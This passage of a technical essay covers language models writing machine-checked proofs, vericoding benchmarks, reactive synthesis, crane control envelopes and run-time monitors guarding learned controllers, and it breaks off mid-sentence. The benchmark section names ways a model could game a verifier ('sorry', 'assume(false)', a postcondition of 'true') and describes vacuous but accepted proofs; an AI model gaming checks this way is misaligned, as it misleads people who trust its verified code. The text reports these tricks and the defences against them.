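Extraction never produces a wrong program, because it builds the program only through valid proof steps. A language model's first program may well be wrong. No proof of a wrong program exists, so the model has to change the program as well as the proof. Once the checker accepts the proof, the theorem is the same as in extraction: for every input a, if P(a) then R(a, f(a)). Anyone relying on the theorem has to trust the specification, the background facts and the checker, but not the model.

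The checkers differ in how much software their users must trust. Lean, a language for both programs and mathematics, reduces every proof to elementary steps that a small core program verifies. Dafny and the Rust verifier Verus rely on an automatic solver for most of the proving, which is a much larger program.

Language models are also good at the lemmas that automatic provers tend to miss. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model, Claude, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. The overall argument was already published, but Claude had to break it into steps that a checker would accept. Mathematicians had started a multi-year project to do this in 2024.

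### The vericoding benchmark

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models succeed at this kind of programming. "Vericoding" is their name for generating verified code from a formal specification, as opposed to "vibe coding" from a description in ordinary language. They collected 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Most specify a single function, and solutions are typically under 100 lines.

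Each model had five attempts on most tasks and received the checker's error messages after each failure. The headline scores count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, so they are higher than any single model's score.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

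The differences are weak evidence about the logics behind the languages. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the models' training in Lean was mostly on mathematics, and that Verus is harder because its programs use machine integers, so the proof has to rule out overflow. Adding plain-language descriptions to the formal specification for part of the benchmark did not help.

The researchers also had to keep the models from cheating. In Lean, "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and in Verus, "assume(false)" makes everything after it provable. A model could also change the postcondition, which states what the output must satisfy, to "true". A script rejected solutions that used these tricks, and the models could not edit the specification.

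A manual check of a sample of successful solutions found no further cheating but many poor specifications. About 9% were too weak, and another 15% were bad translations from another language. The models had solved these tasks as written, but not as the original authors had meant them. Counting these solutions as successes is fair to the models, but it is misleading as a measure of how often they produce useful software.

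The scores are also out of date, since all nine models are from 2025 or earlier and models were already improving quickly. On an older set of 782 Dafny tasks where the program is given and only the proof is missing, the best model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in the 2025 study.

Models have also become better at writing specifications. ScienceToStartup summarises a 2026 evaluation of Claude Code, a version of Claude that uses programming tools, on the CLEVER benchmark. Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems, and 81.3% also passed the benchmark's comparison with a reference specification.

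### Proofs about compiled software

By autumn 2026, language models were proving properties of software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs that Claude wrote about 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, explains that the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

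A fuzz test already contains most of a specification, because it identifies an entry point (the function that receives the input) and defines failure as a crash. Fuzzing checks only the inputs it tries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved a result covering every input under 64 MB. For each of the 239 entry points, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as writing outside the memory set aside for the data) or a failed assertion. The proofs hold for a formal model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

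According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. A binary with 18,000 machine instructions needs about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. The proofs are too long for a person to read, but nobody has to read them because Rocq checks them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML parsing library.

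These are strong results, but a library that always returned the wrong answer would still satisfy the property they prove, as long as it exited normally. Claude went further in at least one case and proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. That kind of proof needs a description of correct output, which a fuzz test does not contain.

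*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) introduces AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that Google DeepMind used to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the system verified a small test program built around Signal's code. The proofs cover sessions and messages between two people and leave out the rest of Signal's library. EconoTimes gives their length as about 6.5 million lines of Lean, while the summary by Kohli and Chaudhuri gives it as over three million.

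*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that human experts decided what to prove and the agents found the proofs in four weeks. People had to review only about 1% of the code base, but that is still tens of thousands of lines, and a mistake there could undermine everything else. As a test, DeepMind put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This is good evidence that the specification is not vacuous, since a specification that every program satisfies would have let both bugs through.

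Both projects proved properties of compiled code, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives the same reason for working on binaries. Leip's team produced a machine-checked proof covering a whole Linux process on x86, the processor family in most desktop computers and many industrial ones. The x86 instruction set is notably harder to model than RISC-V but much more common.

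In other projects, the language model also writes the formal description of the code. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) welcomes this as a way to find bugs but denies that it shows the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. It argues that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling.

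### Accepted proofs that prove little

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, put numbers on this concern. Evaluations often report only how many of a model's programs the verifier accepted. They argue that this figure mixes up three questions, which they call surfaces A, B and C:

- Surface A: does the verifier accept the proof?
- Surface B: does the theorem refer to the specification at all?
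- Surface C: does the specification capture what the user wanted?

One study used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 simple programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so acceptance meant roughly that they end and perform no forbidden operation. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that used a definition from the specification, compared with 2.7% and 2.3% on two harder sets of problems.

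The gap plausibly came from the prompt rather than from cheating by the model, although the experiment didn't isolate the prompt's effect. The prompt was copied from the earlier system and contained an example with no postcondition and a list of expected test results. Dafny assumes such results hold during verification and checks them only when the program runs.

To catch these cases, Vempaty and colleagues propose a rule that takes less than 10 milliseconds to apply. A program passes if at least one of its postconditions mentions a predicate or function defined in the specification. Because the rule checks only names, it rejects a good postcondition that is written out in full and accepts a named predicate that is true of everything.

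One example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition uses a predicate called MaxCorrect, which only requires the result to be at least 0. Given the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0 instead of 7, and the proof is still valid.

To see how common such failures are, they ran hidden tests on Rust programs that their own system, VCG, had labeled as verified. VCG enforces the naming rule on every program it gives that label. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.5%), and on another, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8%). Weak specifications are a likely cause, but the translation into Rust or the tests themselves could also be at fault.

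A stricter check, taken from the second benchmark, turns the postcondition into a small program and tests whether it accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. Of the 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed a set of four checks that included this one. The formal guarantees of the others were inadequate by at least one of the four checks.

### From libraries to controllers

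In some ways, PLC programs are easier than the software in these studies. A single PLC cycle, which turns readings into commands, has the form of a vericoding task, and many control routines are no longer than the benchmark's solutions. These routines mostly use on/off signals and small numbers, and have few loops.

When the controller has only finitely many states, as Holenderski's did, a model checker can verify the code by exploring every reachable state, so nobody needs to invent a proof. Since 2024, research prototypes have combined a language model that writes the code with a model checker that verifies it. One of them, LLM4PLC, runs the code through a compiler and a model checker and returns the errors to the language model for correction. This goes beyond the compiling and testing that Siemens describes for its commercial agent.

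The vericoding results are for Dafny, Verus and Lean, but factories program PLCs in other languages, such as SCL. An engineer could have a model write in Dafny and then translate the program into SCL, as VCG does with Rust, but the translator would also need to be correct. Working on compiled code would avoid this problem but would require a formal model of the PLC's processor and operating software. Manufacturers may not publish enough detail for an outsider to write one.

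The larger difference is in the property being proved. A no-crash theorem for the press controller would show that its software keeps running, but software that runs without a fault can still close the press on the arm. Anthropic's way of turning tests into theorems might transfer better than the no-crash property. A plant's acceptance tests contain statements such as "with both requests active, the press stays open", and a model could generalise each one to all combinations of readings. But this would cover only the dangers that somebody had written a test for.

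Controllers also need a plant model, which creates another way for a machine-written proof to be vacuous. The proofs about libraries assume almost nothing about the input except its size, but a proof about the press needs assumptions about how the arm moves. In Dafny, these would go into the precondition, which the proof assumes is true when the program starts. Suppose a language model writes a precondition that requires the arm to be outside the press and also to be placing a blank in it. No state of the plant satisfies both requirements, so Dafny accepts any postcondition. The naming rule that Vempaty and colleagues propose would miss this error because it examines only postconditions, but a vacuity check on the precondition would catch it.

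Hidden tests are also harder to obtain for a newly built production line than for the Rust benchmarks, which come with known correct answers. The line has no such answers until someone writes a simulator or runs the machines.

A vericoding theorem also covers only one call of a function, which for a PLC means one cycle, but the rule about the press and the arm must hold for as long as the plant runs.

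## Controllers that never stop and machines that move continuously

Manna and Waldinger's theorem, "for every input there is an output", can cover a single PLC cycle, but a controller that runs as long as the plant does needs a different theorem.

The theorem can be extended to whole histories, with x₁, x₂, … as the readings in successive cycles and z₁, z₂, … as the commands. It is too weak if it states only that for every infinite sequence of readings there is an infinite sequence of commands such that the two together satisfy the specification, because those commands may depend on future readings. Suppose a warning lamp must be on in exactly those cycles that come just before someone opens the gate. Every possible history of the gate has a matching history of the lamp, but a controller could produce it only by knowing the next reading in advance. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs*,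 calls this clairvoyance.

To rule it out, the theorem has to put the controller first:

there is a strategy f such that, for every sequence x₁, x₂, …, the commands zₙ = f(x₁, …, xₙ) satisfy the specification.

Each command now depends only on the readings so far. (Burghardt's one-arm theorem has the same order, with the circuit first and the times after it.)

### Solving a game for the press

This statement describes a game between the controller and its environment, which includes the plant and the people in it. In each cycle the environment supplies readings and the controller chooses commands. The controller wins if the infinite run satisfies the specification, so a strategy that always wins is a correct controller. Reactive synthesis is the automatic search for such a strategy. According to Pnueli, Roni Rosner argued in 1988 that the controller should win against every possible environment,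 including a hostile one. This requirement also suits environments that are not hostile, such as robot arms, because a controller that copes with the worst sequence of readings also copes with all the others.

Suppose a press has a stroke that lasts three cycles and cannot stop halfway, and another controller moves an arm next to it. Let k be the number of cycles the arm would need to get inside the press, so k = 0 means the arm is inside. Let s be the number of cycles left in the current stroke, so s = 0 means the press is open. In each cycle, k can fall by at most one, and s falls by one until the press is open. When the press is open, the controller can choose "hold", or "close", which sets s to 3 in the next cycle. The controller loses if the arm is inside during a stroke (k = 0 and s > 0).

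A tool can solve this game by elimination. It starts with every state that is not already lost, then repeatedly removes those from which the environment can force the game out of the remaining set.

- Round 1 removes k = 1 with s = 2 or s = 3, because the arm can enter before the stroke ends.
- Round 2 removes k = 2 with s = 3, because the arm can come one cycle closer, which leads to k = 1 with s = 2.
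- Round 3 removes nothing, so the elimination ends.

The surviving states are those with s = 0 or k ≥ s, and in each of them the controller has a command that keeps the game in a surviving state. When the press is open, "hold" always does this, but "close" does it only if k ≥ 4, because the arm may be one cycle closer by the time the stroke begins. The controller therefore closes the press only if the arm is at least four cycles away. The surviving states form an invariant that the tool computed from the length of the stroke, so no engineer had to invent it.

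### When no controller exists

Specifications for reactive synthesis are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which replaces explicit times with operators such as □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually" and ○ for "in the next cycle". The safety rule for the press becomes □¬(closing ∧ inside), and the liveness rule becomes □(loaded → ◇pressed).

No controller can meet both rules in the game above. Suppose a blank is waiting and the arm is at k = 1. If the controller closes the press, the arm can enter during the stroke. If the controller keeps the press open for as long as the arm stays there, the blank may wait forever. The specification is satisfiable, since some runs obey it, but it is not realizable, because no strategy enforces it in every run. A synthesis tool can report this as a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to defeat every controller. Here, the environment loads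 a blank, keeps the arm at k = 1 while the press is open, and moves it inside as soon as a stroke begins. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), a case study of a small robot, used a tool that can report counter-strategies.

Such a report is much more useful than a first-order prover that searches endlessly because its goal is false. It points the engineer to the missing assumption, which here is that the arm moves at least four cycles away infinitely often, or □◇(k ≥ 4). With that assumption the specification is realizable. The engineer then has to make sure that the arm does withdraw. If the press controller also moved the arm, it could meet the new specification by keeping the arm close for ever, much as an empty production cell met Burghardt's first goal.

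### The cost of an answer

For full LTL, any algorithm that decides whether a controller exists needs, in the worst case, time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. For an input of 10, an exponential function such as 2ⁿ gives 1,024, while the corresponding doubly exponential function gives 2 to the power 1,024, a number with 309 digits.

The fragment GR(1), short for "general reactivity of rank 1", is much cheaper. It allows conditions on the initial state, rules for single steps, and goals of the form

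(□◇a₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇aₘ) → (□◇g₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇gₙ).

In a GR(1) specification, the controller must make every goal true infinitely often if the environment makes every assumption true infinitely often. The press fits this form, with "the arm is at least four cycles away" as the assumption and "no blank is waiting" as the goal. According to *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024), the complexity of synthesis is singly exponential in the number of propositions, and polynomial if that number is fixed. But the ordinary GR(1) method can't be used if even one requirement falls outside the fragment, such as "eventually the robot always stays in some stable zone". The paper presents an algorithm that handles all of LTL and is as efficient as the ordinary method on GR(1) specifications.

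In practice, tools do far better than the worst case. In the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, they had 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory for each of 1,586 LTL specifications. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports that the winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 of them and the runner-up 1,295. *Natural Synthesis* outperformed such tools with the guess-and-check approach that also works for ordinary programs. Reasoning models write a controller in a hardware description language, and a model checker returns counterexamples that the models use to correct the controller.

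Synthesis is harder when several controllers have separate sensors, for example when the press and the robot each have a controller with no access to the other's readings. Pnueli and Rosner proved that the existence of correct strategies is then undecidable in general, even if every controller has finitely many states. Some arrangements remain decidable, such as a pipeline in which only the first controller reads the environment and each passes signals to the next. Namjoshi, Thakkar and Trefler note in *Modular Synthesis of Reactive Programs* that a tool can still list candidate programs and model-check each one. This eventually finds a solution if there is one, and otherwise runs forever. Sending all the signals to one controller avoids the undecidability but makes the game larger.

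Most reactive synthesis tools explore a game rather than derive their answer by rules of proof, so they are not deductive. The exploration is automatic and gives a definite yes or no on whether a controller exists, but the game must be finite. The user gets no readable proof and has to trust the tool or check its controller separately. *A Tableau Method for the Realizability and Synthesis of Reactive Safety Specifications* (2022) offers a deductive alternative, but only for safety specifications.

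### Supervisory control

Supervisory control, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded in the 1980s, starts from a plant model instead of a logical formula. The model is an automaton whose transitions are events. A supervisor can prevent controllable events, such as starting a motor, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a sensor tripping. It should keep the plant within the specification while forbidding no more than necessary. For the press, it would forbid "close" when k is below 4 and leave every other choice to the ordinary control program.

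*Controller Program Synthesis for Industrial Machines* (Peter, 2005) combines a plant model of this kind with game solving to generate programs for the Siemens S7-300, a common industrial controller. Timed automata (automata with clocks) describe the machine's components. A separate part of the specification gives the production goals as safety properties and liveness properties with deadlines. The tool finds a winning strategy, turns it into a program, optimises the program and translates it into PLC code. When the goals change, engineers can reuse the component descriptions and reconfigure the machine without writing a new program by hand.

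This approach is also algorithmic, and its main weakness is the size of the plant model. Ten machines with ten states each have ten billion combined states. In *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers*, Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025) avoid building the combined game at the start by synthesizing a controller from the specification alone. They attach to each command a condition on the plant's future behaviour, which they call a prophecy. For the press, the condition on "close" might be that the arm will stay out until the stroke ends.

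Once a plant model is available, the tool checks these conditions against it and picks commands whose conditions hold. If the plant changes, the tool only has to repeat this second stage. This would ease a problem in Burghardt's work, where a modified cell needed a new proof. A prototype scaled better than the standard method on problems with large plant models, but the approach covers only safety properties.

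### Motion between the cycles

The press game measured distance in whole cycles. That works for an arm with a known top speed, but a crane's stopping distance depends on how fast it is going. An engineer could divide position and speed into a grid and solve the resulting finite game, an approach called finite abstraction. Its main drawback, according to *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026), is that the computation required typically grows exponentially with the number of quantities. With 100 steps for each, two quantities give 10,000 grid cells and six give a trillion.

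The alternative is to reason directly about formulas for continuous motion. A hybrid system combines discrete steps, such as a controller switching on a brake, with motion that follows differential equations. Burghardt also used continuous time, but his axioms contained no speeds or accelerations.

No algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it can reach a given unsafe state, because a hybrid system can imitate a computer. It can store a whole number n as the value 2⁻ⁿ of a continuous variable, halving it to count up and doubling it to count down. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so an algorithm that always decided reachability could also decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Restricting the plant to a small space doesn't help, because all these values lie between 0 and 1. The proof does depend on storing numbers with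 unlimited precision, which is possible in the mathematical model but not in a real machine.

Proofs about particular hybrid systems are still possible. André Platzer's differential dynamic logic (dL) extends ordinary logic with statements about hybrid programs. The formula [α]φ means φ is true after every run of the program α, and ⟨α⟩φ means φ is true after at least one run. The program α* repeats α any number of times, so one theorem about α* covers a controller that never stops.

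To prove [α*]φ, an engineer needs an invariant of α that implies φ. Finding one is often the hard part, as it is in ordinary induction.

### A control envelope for a crane

Consider a crane that moves at speed v towards the end stop of its rail, which is a distance d away. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and its controller chooses between them at intervals of at most T seconds. In dL, one cycle consists of that choice followed by the motion

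d′ = −v, v′ = a,

where a is A or −B. The motion lasts at most T seconds and the speed never falls below zero. The safety requirement is d ≥ 0, which allows the crane to touch the stop only as it comes to rest.

Braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2B), so the natural invariant is

d ≥ v²/(2B).

Proving that braking preserves d ≥ v²/(2B) does not require solving the differential equations. While the crane brakes, d falls at rate v, and v²/(2B) falls at rate 2vB/(2B) = v. Their difference therefore stays constant, so if it was not negative when braking began, it never becomes negative. Since v²/(2B) cannot be negative either, d ≥ 0 throughout.

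This argument uses a differential invariant, a formula that stays true as the motion continues. The function v²/(2B) − d is also a simple barrier certificate, meaning that it separates the permitted starting states from the unsafe ones and does not increase along any motion. Samari and colleagues note that for nonlinear systems, failure to find a barrier certificate does not settle whether the system is safe.

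Acceleration preserves the invariant only if the crane can still stop afterwards. In T seconds the crane travels vT + AT²/2 and reaches speed v + AT. It may therefore accelerate only if

d − (vT + AT²/2) ≥ (v + AT)²/(2B).

Expanding the square gives

(v + AT)²/(2B) = v²/(2B) + (A/B)(vT + AT²/2),

so the condition becomes

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(vT + AT²/2).

It is enough to check the end of the period, because during acceleration the remaining distance shrinks and the stopping distance grows.

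With v = 2 m/s, B = 1 m/s², A = 0.5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the first term is 2 m and the second is 1.5 × 0.2025 m, so the crane may accelerate only if it is at least 2.30375 m from the stop. Rounding this limit down breaks the guarantee. If the crane accelerates for one period from 2.30 m, it has 3.75 mm too little room to brake and hits the stop at about 9 cm/s. For a slower controller with T = 0.5 s, the limit rises to about 3.59 m.

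Together, the conditions for the possible actions form a control envelope. If the crane can also hold its speed, setting A = 0 gives the condition for that action, which requires 2.20 m at 2 m/s. Braking is always allowed. Any controller that meets these conditions is safe, however it chooses its actions, so a run-time check can apply them to an unverified controller. But a controller that always brakes also meets them, so they do not guarantee that the crane ever delivers its load.

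The theorem depends on the braking deceleration B. If worn brakes achieve only 0.8 m/s², the crane needs 2.5 m to come to rest from 2 m/s. If it starts braking 2.30 m from the stop, it hits the stop at more than 0.5 m/s.

### Finding the conditions automatically

*CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) automates this derivation. The engineer supplies a sketch with the possible actions, the differential equations and the safety requirement, but leaves the conditions blank. CESAR fills in the invariant and a condition for each action.

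It begins by treating the problem as a hybrid game, in which one player chooses the actions and the other chooses how long each control period lasts, up to T. The best possible invariant is the set of all states from which the first player can stay safe for ever. This is an exact description, but a controller cannot use it as it stands, because it would have to solve the game in every cycle. CESAR turns it into ordinary arithmetic in several steps:

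1. It restricts the first player to one fallback action, such as braking, repeated for ever. Braking in every cycle produces the same motion as braking without a break, so the loop disappears from the problem.
2. It solves the differential equations, which leaves a formula about all future times t.
3. It removes t by quantifier elimination, a procedure that replaces a formula containing "for all" or "for some" with an equivalent one without them. For the crane, this would leave the stopping-distance condition.
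4. For each action, it works out when one cycle of that action preserves the invariant.

If one fallback action is not enough, CESAR allows the fallback to switch once, then twice, and so on up to a limit. In one test problem, a robot in an L-shaped corridor can move only left or down. If it kept moving left in the upper section, it would crash at the dead end, so it has to turn down at the corner. The turn works only if the robot travels less than the corridor's width in one control period. CESAR found this condition by allowing one switch.

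For a train that must stop before a given point, CESAR produced the same conditions as for the crane, but with ">" in place of "≥", because the train must not even reach the point. The train was one of eight benchmarks, each of which CESAR solved in 14 to 49 seconds on a laptop. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, proved all eight results correct. For six of them, Kabra and colleagues also showed by hand that the conditions were optimal, meaning that they rule out no state or action that a safe controller could use.

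CESAR is the closest of the routes described here to Manna and Waldinger's, because it derives its conditions by the rules of a logic, much as a tableau builds up its output entries. However, it doesn't invent the program's structure, which the engineer has to supply. It also depends on quantifier elimination, whose running time grows doubly exponentially, so success on these small problems is little evidence that it would work on a whole plant. When the differential equations have no convenient solution, CESAR has to approximate, and the resulting conditions are safe but may be stricter than necessary.

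Realistic physics often creates this difficulty. *Verified Control Envelope Synthesis for Hybrid Systems* (Kabra, 2024) describes a train envelope that accounts for every force in the US Federal Railroad Administration's train model. The equations fall outside the part of real arithmetic that algorithms can decide, and the magnitudes of some forces are unknown at the time of the proof. Researchers developed the envelope by hand, as a target for future synthesis tools.

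*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) removes several of CESAR's restrictions. Its method handles a much wider range of hybrid games, including games with hostile environments and with liveness goals as well as safety goals. It works backwards through the game and labels each decision point with a condition under which the controller can still win. For loops, it tries a candidate invariant and then checks it, so a wrong candidate wastes time but does not make the result unsafe.

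The new tool solved five new problems in 21 to 233 seconds that neither CESAR nor another tool, NYCS, could solve. In one, a car must keep a safe distance from a car ahead that may brake suddenly. In another, a vehicle stays safe only if it keeps changing direction at the right moments forever. On CESAR's eight benchmarks, the new tool took about as long as CESAR did on the same computer.

NYCS solved all 25 problems in which a quadcopter had to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. The new tool solved 17 and ran out of time on the rest. However, NYCS requires a specific number for every parameter, while the new tool can produce a formula like the crane's, which holds for all values of A, B and T.

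In one of the five problems, a version of the train problem, the controller decides when to interrupt the motion. It could win this hybrid game by interrupting infinitely often within a second, so that the model's clock never reached the moment when the train would pass the stopping point. No physical controller can do this, and Kabra and colleagues ruled it out by requiring at least one unit of time to pass in each round.

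### A safety controller for a collaborative robot

Equations of motion are less helpful when the main uncertainty is what a person will do. *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) studies a welding cell at a UK company. An operator and a robot arm exchange workpieces across a bench, and the robot takes them to a spot welder. A light barrier detects someone reaching across the bench, and a laser range finder detects someone approaching the welder.

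Their model replaces distances with a few areas, such as "in the cell" and "at the welding spot", and assigns probabilities to errors, such as a 5% chance that the range finder misses an entry into the cell. The safety controller can respond to a hazard by stopping the robot, limiting its force or slowing it down as a person approaches, and can resume work afterwards. They use a probabilistic model checker and an evolutionary search to look for controllers that balance risk, productivity and nuisance to the operator.

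This method uses algorithmic search rather than deduction, and it does not provide certainty. Starting from hazardous states in the model, the average probability of avoiding an accident rose from 87% without the controller to 97% with it. From the worst state, the probability was 63% with or without the controller. Gleirscher and colleagues argue that the comparisons matter more than the exact figures because accurate probabilities are hard to obtain.

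In exchange, the method can compare safe designs that differ in usefulness. In a version of the model that leaves out warnings to the operator, the results were as follows (both scores are in the model's own units):

| Response to a hazard | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| No safety controller | 64.19 | 291 |
| Always stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| Limit force at the bench, stop if someone enters the cell | 44.75 | 9 |
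| Limit force at the bench, adapt speed if someone enters the cell | 51.42 | 68 |

The third option looks attractive, since it is about 21% more productive than always stopping and adds little risk.

The team translated one synthesized controller into executable code and ran it in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell. The controller passed all 100 randomised tests, in which the operator reached across the bench and then walked to the welder. Its slowest response took about 40 milliseconds. The pandemic kept the researchers out of the laboratory, so they did not test the controller on the physical cell.

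Another test broke the model's assumption that there was only one operator, who could not be in two places at once. One operator reached across the bench while a second walked up to the welder. The controller handled the first hazard correctly, but it did not warn the second operator or turn off the welder.

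## Guarding a learned controller with proved logic

Suppose a neural network drives the crane. The crane is moving at 2 m/s, 2.2 m from the end stop of its rail, and the network requests full acceleration. Nobody has proved anything about the network, but a run-time check against the control envelope can still protect the crane. One control cycle runs like this:

1. The sensors report d = 2.2 m and v = 2 m/s.
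2. The network proposes to accelerate at 0.5 m/s².
3. The monitor evaluates the envelope's condition for acceleration, which requires at least 2.30375 m at this speed. The request fails.
4. The fallback controller brakes instead. At 1 m/s² the crane needs 2.0 m to stop, so if the fallback stays in charge, the crane comes to rest 20 cm before the end stop.
5. After 0.1 s the cycle starts again with new readings and a new request.

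Without the monitor, the crane would accelerate for 0.1 s. Even if it then braked at full force, it would hit the stop at about 46 cm/s.

### The guarding theorem

Let I be a set of permitted states, all of them safe. For the crane, I contains the states with d ≥ v²/(2B). The monitor is a test ok(s, c) of a state s and a command c, and the fallback controller is a function b that picks a command for each state. The engineer proves two facts:

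- If s is in I and ok(s, c) is true, then the plant stays safe for the whole control period after command c and is in I at the end of it.
- If s is in I, then ok(s, b(s)) is true.

Let N be any function that proposes commands. The guarded controller sends N(s) if ok(s, N(s)) is true, and b(s) otherwise. If the plant starts in I, it stays safe forever. The proof is by induction over control periods. If a period starts in I, the command sent passes the test, so the period is safe and ends in I.

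The proof uses no property of N. N could be a network with a billion parameters, a random number generator or an attacker, and retraining the network leaves the proof valid. This is the main attraction of guarding. The theorem does need four conditions, though:

- The measured state matches the real one, or differs from it by no more than the proof allows.
- The plant obeys the plant model during every period.
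- The fallback controller keeps the plant safe from every permitted state.
- The check and the switch finish within the period that the proof assumes.

The last condition is easy to overlook. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), an operator remotely controls a humanoid robot, and a filter changes commands that would bring its tool too close to the wrong switch. The control loop should finish within 20 ms. It averaged about 9 ms, but it overran in 417 samples in one arrangement of the equipment and 44 in another, and the longest cycle took 36.8 ms. If a crane controller overran its 0.1 s period in the same proportion as that longest cycle, the crane would need 2.56 m to accelerate safely from 2 m/s, but a monitor that still used 0.1 s in its check would allow it to accelerate at 2.31 m.

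### Simplex

The Simplex architecture is the oldest of the common designs. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without guarantees, a high-assurance controller that may perform worse, and a decision module that switches between them. The high-assurance controller doesn't have to do the same job as the high-performance one, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental. The proof stays small because a controller that only has to stop a crane, for example, needs much less logic than one that has to deliver its load.

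Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built two such systems in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). One balances a pole at the end of a motor-driven arm, with a small neural network as the high-performance controller and a simple linear formula as the safe one. The state x consists of two angles and two angular speeds. The monitor computes an instability index, xᵀPx, where the matrix P describes an ellipsoid of states from which the safe controller can recover. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. When it reaches 1, the safe controller takes over, and the network regains control only when the index has dropped to 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching. In a test with a strong push, the network drove the pole towards instability, the monitor switched controllers, and the safe controller restored the balance.

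The monitor also switches to the fallback if the network's answer arrives late, so a slow network doesn't break the timing condition. This matters because a full exchange with the network took up to 3.98 ms of the 4 ms period.

However, this monitor checks only the current state, not where the network's command will lead. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting one step ahead. They left this out because computing time was short, the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true region of recovery, and the problem never arose in their experiments. In the crane example, a monitor of this kind would let the crane accelerate at 2.2 m and 2 m/s, which is still a permitted state. It would switch to braking one period later, too late to prevent the collision at 46 cm/s. The pendulum experiment is good evidence that the switching works, but the guarding theorem does not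 cover this monitor.

### Shields from temporal logic

A shield is a guard that a tool synthesizes from a finite plant model and a safety specification in temporal logic. The solution to the press game already contains one, since it permits "close" only if the arm is at least four cycles away. If a learned controller requests "close" while the arm is three cycles away, the shield sends "hold" instead.

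A shield can also restrict the available actions before the learned component chooses one, so it can protect a machine while the network is still training on it. In the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), shielded learners performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and often learned better. The main drawback is that somebody has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. The model has to be finite and small enough to solve, so shielding suits presses, gates and conveyor interlocks better than six-jointed arms.

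### ModelPlex: a monitor from an unfinished proof

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the monitor itself by deduction. They start from a hybrid program that an engineer has already proved safe in differential dynamic logic. Their example is a water tank holding x litres, with a maximum of m. The controller chooses a flow f in litres per second, negative for draining, and chooses again within at most ε seconds. The proved model allows any flow with

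−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

With m = 100, x = 99.95 and ε = 0.1, for example, the inflow may be at most 0.5 litres per second.

To obtain a monitor, ModelPlex sets up a different theorem: some run of the model leads from the previous readings to the current ones. In the logic this is a formula of the form ⟨α⟩φ. A theorem prover applies its rules to remove the program step by step, solving the differential equation on the way. It cannot finish the proof, because whether the theorem holds depends on the actual readings. What remains is arithmetic. If x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ are the new level, the chosen flow and the elapsed time, the remainder for the tank is

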